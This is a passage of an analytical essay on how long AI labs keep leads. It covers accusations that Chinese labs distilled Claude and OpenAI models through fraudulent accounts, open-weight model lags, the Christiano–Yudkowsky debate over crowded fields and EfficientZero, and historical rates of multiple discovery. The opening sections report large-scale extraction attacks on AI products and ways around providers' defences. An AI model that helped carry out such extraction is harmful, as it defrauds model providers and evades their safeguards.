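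OpenAI complained in early 2025 that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs, and since then the accusations have become larger and more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. If an exchange runs to 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax's share comes to about 130 billion tokens, over thirty times what DeepSeek needed for its student models. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a follower can evidently start copying almost at once.

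By September Anthropic was accusing at least seven Chinese labs of secretly using Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures, including more than 151 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba between May and July, and more than 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes similar accusations in a US government advisory of 8 September. At the end of the month, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot too.

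Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic's accusations are meant to hold China back. Tian isn't neutral, since Anthropic later named SenseTime as well. Anthropic isn't neutral either, because it sells access to Claude and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

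Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, they only count attempts to copy. As EconoTimes notes, the disclosures don't quantify what distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Only the accused labs could measure how much the copying helped, by comparing a model trained with Claude's outputs against the same model trained without them.

Labs can defend themselves against distillation. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut distillation of Claude by 90% to 99%. The company acknowledged that it had turned away significant revenue and hadn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to bypass the defences. It expects that it and the companies trying to copy Claude will keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

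One lab's defences may also send copiers elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a claim from anonymous sources that Anthropic's new restrictions pushed the two Chinese labs towards OpenAI's flagship model. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, but one would expect it if several companies sell models of similar ability, because a copier needs only the one that is easiest to copy.

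### Models anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so any company with suitable hardware can run, modify and build on the model without having to replicate it. The delay between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore limits how long a leading lab can keep a capability from everyone else. That delay will usually be longer than the leading lab's lead over its closest rival, because the second lab to reach a capability is often another closed one.

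Epoch AI measured this delay with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. The gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The method favors open models. For each day, it finds the last date when the best model overall wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the delay grows to six months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by about 8 points.

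There are other reasons to think the true delay is longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. An index of released models also can't include those that companies keep private.

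The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

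So the delay seems to have grown slightly on Epoch's general index and shrunk on AISI's hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from October that the delay in hacking ability is six to seven months, near the top of AISI's range. These studies use different tests and models, and together they don't show a clear trend, but in all of them the delay is usually several months rather than years.

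AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how quickly open models will match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These two made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured, and an average over many small advances may be a poor guide to a big one. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers still found it well behind the leading American models. GPT-4 was another large advance, and according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match it.

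Open weights are also available only as long as companies keep releasing them. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but when Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

### Why it matters which one is happening

Suppose there are two fields with five labs each. In one, each lab makes the relevant kind of discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year. In the other, the discoveries are ten times harder, and the rate is 0.05. Rivals copy at the same rate of 1.5 in both. The average leads are:

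| | Easier discoveries (λ = 0.5) | Harder discoveries (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying at the full rate | 1.5 months | 1.9 months |
| Copying cut by 90% | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| No copying | 6 months | 5 years |

As long as copying is easy, leads are so similar in fields with easier and harder discoveries that an observer could hardly tell the two apart. But good security adds only a few months to the lead where discoveries are easier, and can add years where they are harder. We therefore can't assume that leads will stay short unless we know what kept them short in the past. Only the field with easier discoveries fits the argument that many searchers find the same things.

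The dispute over Chinese labs is partly about how much of their progress depends on American models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, better security could lengthen the American lead considerably. If the Chinese labs would have made most of the progress anyway, security will lengthen the lead much less, and the lead will depend more on who has the computing power.

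Secrecy can also slow independent discovery if the whole industry adopts it, because each lab then has fewer of other people's ideas to build on. A single lab that stops publishing mainly protects its own results. If industry-wide secrecy halved the rate of discovery for the five labs in the first column, from 0.5 to 0.25, the first success would take nearly ten months instead of five, and the lead without copying would double to a year.

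## Which fields count as crowded

Short leads depend partly on how many labs are searching, so the crowded-field argument requires a reason to expect many labs. Christiano gives one in his second premise, that a field worth a lot of money will generally have a lot of people in it.

A valuable advance can still attract few attempts if inventors expect to keep little of its value or if each attempt is expensive. Suppose a serious attempt costs $5 million, exactly one attempt will succeed, and every attempt has the same chance. If inventors expect the winner to collect $1 billion, that prize supports 200 attempts. If the advance is worth $1 billion to the world but they expect the winner to keep only 2% of that, the prize is $20 million and supports four attempts, because a fifth would make them all lose money on average. If each attempt costs $200 million, even a prize of $1 billion supports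 only five.

So a field can be very valuable and still have few people in it, because inventors can't keep the value, can't see it, or can't afford to look for it. Christiano can accept this, since he claimed only a tendency. But anyone who can decide afterwards whether a field was crowded can explain away almost any surprise. Yudkowsky accused him of something close to this in November 2021.

### EfficientZero

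The argument was about EfficientZero, a program that *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had just described. It learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, it averaged 190.4% across the games, with a median of 116.0%. (The final version of the paper gives 194.3% and 109.0%.) DQN, a well-known earlier program, had needed 500 times as much data to reach a similar level.

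EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. MuZero did badly with so little data, and Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- MuZero's model learned only from rewards, estimates of future success and the moves its search preferred, which say little about what is on the screen. EfficientZero also predicts its own internal description of the next screen, which contains hundreds of numbers, and checks the prediction against what it then sees.
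- MuZero tried to predict the exact moment of each reward. In Pong it is hard to say on which frame a player will lose the point, but easy to say that a player who doesn't move will soon lose it. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps.
- Records of old games reflect the program's old, worse play. EfficientZero uses its current model to correct the lessons it draws from them.

Yudkowsky told Christiano that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" his view. He considered MuZero's line of research the closest thing at the time to a path towards general AI, and he believed DeepMind had worked hard on it. He had also seen that MuZero trained on 200 million frames and understood that EfficientZero needed 100,000. Holden Karnofsky later pointed out that this allowed for an improvement of up to 2,000 times. (The benchmark actually allows 100,000 actions of four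 frames each, or about 400,000 frames, so the ceiling was nearer 500.)

EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous record, but Yudkowsky thought this was a poor measure of the size of the advance. He wanted to know how much more data the older method would need to play equally well, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. The writer Gwern Branwen's rough estimate was 3.8 times as much, if scores rise in proportion to data. With the same amount of data, the more data-efficient version of MuZero scored about 50% and EfficientZero scored 190%. Yudkowsky asked the paper's first author for a better figure, but the team hadn't measured it.

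A fourfold gain didn't impress Christiano much. He guessed that MuZero was twice as efficient as the best method of a year earlier, which was about four times as efficient as the one before that. Together with the latest fourfold gain, that would be about a 32-fold improvement over three years, or slightly more than threefold a year, so the latest gain was only slightly above average. He suspected that the true figure was higher than Gwern's, which would make the gain "at least possibly surprising".

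He also argued that the record had been easy to beat. A small academic group held it with a method called SPR, and MuZero had never held it. SPR was better than MuZero at predicting what would happen next but didn't search through possible moves. Joining SPR's predictions to MuZero's search was an obvious thing to try, and Christiano thought a simple combination of the two published methods would have beaten the record by a good margin. He thought academics hadn't tried it because MuZero was hard to reproduce.

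This answer bothered Yudkowsky more than the number did. He complained that Christiano had to "defy or excuse" the Atari result, and that the excuse was that nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years. The same excuse may also apply to the prototype that leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if that prototype also came from a line of work that people had neglected for the two years since an earlier version.

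Richard Ngo pointed out that DeepMind believed learning from less data was on the path to general AI, and that it had used Atari games to measure progress. He asked why DeepMind hadn't worked on this problem if progress is smooth because people work directly on what matters. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind didn't find the two-hour version of the problem interesting. He would count the result against his view if DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress.

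The facts that came out over the next few days mostly favoured him. A friend at DeepMind told Beth Barnes that the company had tried the main trick before it was concentrating on data efficiency, found that it didn't help, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a paper with similar results almost at once, in which adding SPR's kind of prediction to MuZero roughly doubled MuZero's efficiency.

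On 5 November Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary software progress and did not challenge Christiano's view. Three weeks later he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point". He blamed himself partly for forgetting that the results people get excited about tend to look bigger than they are.

He also pointed out, fairly, that most weeks are boring even if progress comes in jumps, so Christiano will win a little credit most weeks and Yudkowsky should win more of it back once every year or two. For instance, suppose Christiano gives a 5% chance that a given result will be a big jump and Yudkowsky gives 15%. Each boring result then favours Christiano by about 1.1 to one and each jump favours Yudkowsky by three to one, so one jump cancels about ten boring results. EfficientZero was one boring result, but nobody in the conversation had a list of the others.

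### How crowded is crowded enough

When Yudkowsky pressed him, Christiano placed five areas of research in order, from least to most crowded:

1. EfficientZero's benchmark
2. language modelling in 2016
3. computer vision in 2014
4. language modelling in 2021
5. computer vision in 2021

He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far beyond the last of these. He thought even language modelling in 2021 wasn't very competitive, because it was still three to four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. He didn't say what he was measuring, but when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed spending in September, he guessed that the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. If he meant research spending, language modelling was receiving between $10 million and $100 million a year.

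Christiano accepted that "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded" would count against his view, but he wanted numbers for both "big" and "crowded". He would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work, because larger and more competent teams with over $100 million in funding were already working on robots. He said advances could still come from unexpected areas, but those areas would be less neglected when the stakes were higher.

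Christiano and Yudkowsky then tried applying this to machine translation, but it was difficult. Yudkowsky thought good translation was within reach and would be very valuable, yet he guessed that only about 300 programmers in the world were working on it, most of them adapting existing methods to new languages. In his view, Silicon Valley didn't find it exciting, and people can overlook an opportunity for any length of time. Christiano thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate. To say how surprised he would be, he would need to look up how many people Google employed on it and how much it earned.

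But he reasonably asked in return why, if people can overlook a valuable thing indefinitely, Yudkowsky expected this to matter for transformative AI and not for translation. Both of them thought the likely outcome in translation was boring progress by Google.

Christiano pictured boring progress as a big language model with some extra training on translation. This is close to what happened, though OpenAI's general chatbots became good translators at least as visibly as any Google system did. If we go by Yudkowsky's 300 programmers, the field seems not to have been crowded. It was much more crowded if we count everyone who was improving language models, and they did most of the important work.

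### Redrawing the field after a surprise

A commenter on the November log turned this into a general objection. Start-ups regularly succeed where large companies fail. Someone defending Christiano can reply that the field was uncrowded because no other company was working on the start-up's particular problem. But why define the field as that problem and not as software? Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight at the time of the Wright brothers, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group one day reaches transformative AI with a new technology, a defender could say that the new technology was uncrowded even though AI as a whole was crowded.

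The claim that giant leaps come from uncrowded fields can't fail if fields are defined narrowly enough. Suppose 200 teams are working on the same task, each with its own method. If each method counts as a separate field, a giant leap by any of the teams would come from an uncrowded field, because no other team was using that method.

In reply, Christiano defined a field by its task. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. New technologies usually start out weak, so he expected people in a big area to invest heavily in one before it takes the lead, as he thought they had with solar power, digital computers and early cars. Observers can therefore see the new technology catching up. He made an exception for private projects, which might do 20 person-years of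 work before announcing anything and so look like a sudden jump to outsiders.

The commenter wasn't fully satisfied, because a new idea might make the curve much steeper from then on without making it jump, and nobody can foresee that by extending the old curve. Christiano found this broadly compatible with his own view. I think that's right, but it limits how much warning people can expect if his view is correct. They would get some once the new idea had appeared, and perhaps none before.

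Another commenter suggested looking at all start-ups, not just the winners. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would clearly be missing good opportunities, whereas a 10% return would look like an ordinary reward for risk. This is a sensible check on whether investors find good opportunities, but it doesn't show whether progress is smooth. Even if a thousand investors had each correctly judged their chance of a giant success at one in a thousand, the one success would still be a giant jump.

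Christiano, Ngo and colleagues had already talked about the Wright brothers in September, when they discussed whether important secrets are common. Rob Bensinger attributed to Yudkowsky the view that the brothers knew something valuable that others didn't. He attributed to Christiano the view that plenty of people could see that somebody might build a flying machine, but also saw that it wouldn't make them rich, and that the brothers happened to care about flying for its own sake. Christiano himself granted only that the brothers "knew a bit of stuff".

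The history of the airplane partly supports both views. Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department, was also trying to build one, and his machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. So other people knew the problem was worth working on, but the Wrights' better-funded rival still failed to solve it. The Wrights had worked out how to control an aircraft and had tested wing shapes in their own wind tunnel. What they learned is the kind of secret Yudkowsky has in mind. But by the time aircraft mattered a lot, many companies were building them.

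Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work. But he thought "a lot" might mean 20 or even 200 people, and that core research teams often don't improve much beyond about 50 people. Christiano's conclusion also depends on the work costing something like $100 billion, several groups spending $10 billion first, and that $10 billion buying a large part of the benefit.

Forecasters can settle the boundary by choosing it before anyone knows the result. They would name a task and a measure of success, count the groups that had aimed at that measure in the past year and the money they had spent, and say how many years' worth of progress would count as a giant jump. Counting the different methods those groups were trying would also help, because 200 teams with one method are much less likely to find an unexpected path than 200 teams with 50.

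Christiano's list of five areas is a start on this, but it ranks the areas and gives hardly any numbers. He also drew it up after seeing EfficientZero, so we can't use it to judge whether he would have called that benchmark uncrowded beforehand. To his credit, he kept offering to make predictions in advance. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event, Christiano told him that the present was too unlike the crowded future Christiano expected.

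### Nvidia's markup

Christiano did once name a market and a company in advance. On 14 September 2021 he said that Nvidia sold its graphics chips, which most labs use to train AI, at about ten times their cost because of its lead over other chipmakers. Yudkowsky remarked that this was a rather un-Christiano-like state of affairs. Christiano replied that the lead hadn't been worth much in the past, since few people bought the chips for anything but games. Now that it was worth more, he didn't expect it to last, since Google had already caught up very quickly with its own AI chips. He predicted that Nvidia's markup would erode, making computing power cheaper, and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as TSMC.

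He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. He said this only made him like the bet more.

For about a year he seemed to be right. Nvidia's shares fell by half in 2022, more than TSMC's did, and its gross margin, the share of sales left after direct product costs, dropped from 65% to 57%. After ChatGPT's release, every large technology company wanted Nvidia's chips. In the year to January 2025 the margin was 75%, so Nvidia charged about four times its direct costs, up from just under three times in 2021. The margin was still about 71% a year later. These figures cover the whole company, so they aren't directly comparable with Christiano's factor of ten. Between the forecast and the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times.

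Christiano didn't say when the markup would erode, so it still could. But he was badly wrong about the years that followed, and his forecast relied on the same reasoning as the crowded-field argument, that a big profit attracts competitors and competitors remove the advantage. Consistent with the second premise, Nvidia's profits did attract competitors. Google, Amazon and AMD all make AI chips, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use up to a million of Google's. But Nvidia still had its advantage four years later, because demand grew faster than its competitors could supply it and a great deal of AI software works best on Nvidia's hardware.

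The failure is only weak evidence against small steps, since a shortage can raise a company's prices even while its technical lead shrinks. Yudkowsky doesn't get any credit for it either, because he declined to make his own prediction.

### Frontier AI in 2026

If we define the field now as general-purpose AI models, judged by how much paid work they can do, it is extremely crowded in terms of spending. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025. That growth is fast, but far short of the tenfold jump in a single year that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

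Most of that money buys buildings and chips, and many of the chips serve customers, so the total doesn't measure research spending. A more useful figure is Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. That is 50 to 500 times what Christiano's remarks imply for all of language modelling in 2021.

He expected investment in the trillions by the time of transformative AI, and he said that even with investment a few orders of magnitude lower, a single big success from an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view. A few orders of magnitude below a trillion is a few billion or less. AI investment has reached that level, so he can no longer easily excuse a surprise by saying that the field was small.

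The number of labs has grown much less than the money. By a reasonable count, five can train a frontier model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several Chinese labs are some months behind, with far less computing power. We would expect this from the calculation at the start of the section, because the cost of a serious attempt has risen along with the prize, so hundreds of billions of dollars can still support only a handful of labs.

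Their research bets are also alike. All five train large transformers or close relatives on huge amounts of text and other data, then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. They surely differ in details they don't publish. But if the decisive idea lies outside this approach, five labs making similar bets won't search for it five times as hard as one lab would.

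Some researchers are trying less common approaches. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, left in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of how the physical world behaves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 and has said little about its methods. That sum is at least 30 times the yearly spending implied for language modelling in 2021, so by money alone even one start-up passes a mark that Christiano used for comparison. But any given unusual approach may have only one or two teams working on it, and $3 billion is easily enough to pay the 50 core researchers Yudkowsky thinks a project can use.

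Such a team would still be short of computing power. In November 2021 Christiano guessed that a year of progress in software was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. At that rate, a team with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would need methods six to seven years ahead of theirs to match them. EfficientZero's fourfold gain, if it carried over to other tasks, would be worth two years of progress.

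## How often scientists and inventors make the same discovery

If several groups are looking for the same advance, more than one of them will probably find it. The history of science and invention has far more cases to check than AI does. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

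In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) called a discovery made by more than one person or group a multiple, and one made by only one a singleton. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes multiples as independent and "often" simultaneous. Because they aren't always simultaneous, one discoverer can have a long lead over another. If two people make the same discovery 40 years apart, the world probably didn't depend on the first of them, but the first was still 40 years ahead.

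### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four men observed sunspots in 1611, for example, and two astronomers separately predicted Neptune's position. Ogburn and Thomas wanted to show that inventions depend on existing knowledge as well as on talented people. For instance, once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was very likely to combine them into a steamboat.

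Merton, who collected 264 multiples, went further. He thought singletons were the unusual cases that need explaining, and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He believed many discoveries look like singletons only because other scientists working toward the same result stopped when they read about it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until others made them again.

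Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition is close to what Christiano means by a crowded field. Merton also pointed out that people had kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discoveries for centuries, and complained that hardly anyone had taken it further in the 40 years since the 1922 list.

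A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because its compilers look for multiples and don't count singletons, the discoveries that nobody duplicated. 264 multiples would be a large share of 1,000 discoveries but a tiny share of a million. Ogburn thought a list of singletons would prove little, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something well known. He was right, but this also makes Merton's claim hard to test, since a singleton that others were about to find looks the same in the record as one that nobody else would ever have found.

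Many of the entries also group work that isn't really the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, by the management scholar Michaël Bikard, reports that critics attacked the 1922 list as imprecise about what counts. The list credits both Archimedes and Simon Stevin with the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived more than 1,800 years apart. It also lists both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley under "flying machine", although Langley's attempt at piloted flight failed.

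The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that lists of discoveries made more than once put different inventions under one general name. Don Patinkin, another economist, wanted to credit people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not a passing remark that looks important in hindsight. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan questioned one of the best-known entries, which treats Gregor Mendel's pea experiments and the work of three botanists in 1900 as the same discovery. He argued that Mendel had been studying how plants hybridise, and that biologists only later made him the founder of genetics.

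### What chance alone would produce

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in 1963 that chance might explain the pattern in lists of discoveries made more than once. In his example, 1,000 blindfolded men each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and grab one at random. On average, 368 of the apples have no one grabbing them, 368 have one man, 184 have two, and 61 have three. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed this into a model of scientific discovery.

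Let m be the average number of people or groups who would discover a given idea if none heard about the others. If they search independently, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events. The chance that nobody finds the idea is e^−m, and the chance that exactly one person or group does is m·e^−m. Among ideas that somebody finds, the share discovered more than once (multiples) is therefore (1 − e^−m − m·e^−m)/(1 − e^−m).

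| Average number of discoverers (m) | Nobody finds it | One group finds it | Several groups find it | Multiples as a share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Price's apples correspond to m = 1. At that value, 1,000 ideas should produce 264 multiples, which is the number on Merton's list. The list has 179 with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four, fairly close to the model's predictions of 184, 61 and 15. It also has 17 with five or more, but the model predicts only about four. We would expect this excess if some ideas attract far more searchers than others, though compilers may also be more likely to notice a discovery with many claimants.

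Even if the Poisson model fit the data perfectly, that wouldn't show that m, the mean number of discoverers per idea, is about 1 for most ideas. Suppose there are 10,000 obscure ideas with m = 0.05 and 100 famous problems with m = 1. Scientists will make about 551 discoveries, and about 39 of these, or 7%, will be multiples. Somebody who sees only a list of the multiples will find about 30 with two discoverers and six with three. In the Poisson model, the ratio of the second number to the first is m/3, so this person will estimate that m is about 0.63 for all ideas and conclude that 28% of discoveries are multiples. The estimate is too high because most of the multiples come from the famous problems, while most discoveries come from the obscure ideas.

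Simonton ran simulations of several versions of the model, including some in which scientists hear about one another's results and some in which certain ideas are easier to find. They all produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of undiscovered ideas. Brannigan and his colleague Richard Wanner proposed another version, in which each discovery of an idea makes another discovery of it less likely. We therefore can't work out from the lists how many important ideas would have had no second discoverer.

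### Measured rates

To measure how often discoveries are duplicated, researchers need a sample that includes discoveries nobody duplicated. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts at this measurement in *How common is independent discovery?*

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. 63% said someone else had published their result first at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, this implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. At that risk, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten to publication at least once. That is a lot for a group that included people early in their careers, so 2.5% may be too low.

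The best data come from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. They counted two teams as racing if the second had deposited its structure before the first team's became public.

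In one race to determine the structure of a pair of linked proteins, a team in Leiden collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team caught up and deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, one week before the Leiden team. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team wrote that both teams had found essentially the same arrangement of the two proteins.

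Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 protein structures from 1999 to 2017. Just under 5% of the structures were in a race. After a team deposited a structure, the chance that a rival would publish it first was 2.9%. Clancy, citing an earlier version of the study, gives 2.9% as the share of proteins discovered independently more than once. In the published paper, it is the risk of being beaten to publication during only the last few months of a project.

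The full overlap is probably larger than the main count, which leaves out near-ties, where the two structures became public less than two weeks apart, and teams that had started experiments but hadn't deposited a structure when a rival published. But Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50% similar, so the count may include some teams doing somewhat different work.

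They also studied the teams that lost before depositing their structures. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to deposit than teams that lost afterwards, and were more likely to use a similar published structure to help solve their own. They had begun independently, but some probably used the winner's structure to finish.

Two other studies searched the text and citations of scientific papers. One, by Painter and colleagues, looked for new technical terms in evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011, because they reasoned that a new term often marks an idea from another field. According to Clancy, they found 3,488 new terms that remained in use, and 197 of these (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is a more plausible rate of independent discovery, because the same author could have written more than one of the papers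 that introduced a term.

Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite side by side, which suggests that they credit both papers with the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs and measured how alike the papers in each pair were, for example by comparing their wording and publication dates. In INSEAD Knowledge, he recalls learning some years into the work that several other teams had begun studying the same phenomenon.

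But his pairs don't give us a rate, because we don't know how many of the 29.3 million papers in his database could have qualified. A pair counted only if both papers had enough citations and enough of the citing papers were available in full. If one paper in 100 could have qualified, there would be 3.7 pairs for every 100 eligible papers, but if one in ten could have, there would be only about 0.4. The method also misses any discovery for which nearly all the credit went to one team.

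The lowest figure comes from American patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else had applied earlier, and the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%. This rate must miss many cases, since an inventor who learns that a rival has already applied may never file. Clancy also roughly estimates later reinvention from the patents examiners cited when rejecting new applications, and gets at most 8% over a decade.

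### The most promising ideas attract the most people

All these rates average over many unimportant discoveries. Hill and Stein found that papers about structures in a race received an average of 26.2 citations over the next five years, compared with 17.2 for papers about other structures. This difference alone doesn't show that scientists could tell beforehand which structures would be important.

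Hill and Stein studied this more directly in *Race to the Bottom*. According to Clancy, they predicted each protein structure's citations using only information available before anyone began work, such as the number of earlier papers on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. In their main data, the group of similar proteins with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group.

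If m were 0.05 for the median group and 50 times higher for the most popular one, the Poisson model would predict that multiples make up 2.5% of discoveries in the median group and 78% in the most popular group. The real difference is probably smaller, because submissions include follow-up work on already published structures.

Competition also made teams hurry. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped* reports that scientists deposited the most contested structures two months faster than less important ones. Stein (2021) found that these structures were of lower quality, and that both effects were weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This suggests that the teams were reacting to their rivals rather than working on easier proteins.

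Hill and Stein put the risk of losing at 8.1%, nearly three times the overall figure, when they looked at races in which one team had published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the other had lost soon after depositing. Structural biologists in a survey guessed a much higher risk, 27%, for a very promising project, although some may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap that the archive doesn't record.

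The evidence from other fields is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery at some point, even after he controlled for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million American patents and found that examiners more often cited the valuable ones when rejecting later applications. Clancy gives little weight to the patent result, and examiners may know the valuable patents better.

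When everybody knows how valuable a discovery would be, many teams can pursue it at once, and more than one can succeed at nearly the same time. In 2020 INSEAD Knowledge counted more than 150 teams working on a Covid-19 vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine worked, and Moderna announced the same about its own a week later. But neither team started from nothing, since the two vaccines used the same basic technology and relied on some of the same earlier research.

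### How long an idea would wait

Merton could object that most of these studies count only people who were already working on the same problem, and miss others who might have started later if nobody had published the answer. Clancy therefore estimates how long it would take someone else to discover an idea if the first discoverer gave up, using the same kind of calculation as the search model discussed earlier.

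Suppose there is a 2 to 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish the idea. The chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years is then 54 to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). If the 2 to 3% applies to the whole length of a two-year project, the range rises to 74 to 82%. In both cases, it is more likely than not that nobody else will publish the idea for two decades. At 10% a year, which Clancy considers possible for important ideas, the chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years falls to 12%.

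The answer depends heavily on the period the risk covers. Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only a few months. If that period averages four months and the risk stays constant, the risk is about 8.5% a year, and the chance that a structure would still be undiscovered after 20 years is only 17%. That probably exaggerates how quickly a second team would appear. Teams often start, and therefore finish, at about the same time because a new method has become available, so the risk may be much lower in other years.

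Averages also hide the differences between ideas. Suppose the average yearly chance of rediscovery is 3%, but it is 1% for nine ideas in ten and 21% for the tenth. After 20 years, 82% of the larger group will not have been rediscovered, compared with less than 1% of the smaller group. Similarly, Clancy thinks that in science as a whole, other people would eventually have found most of the main ideas, but not most of the details.

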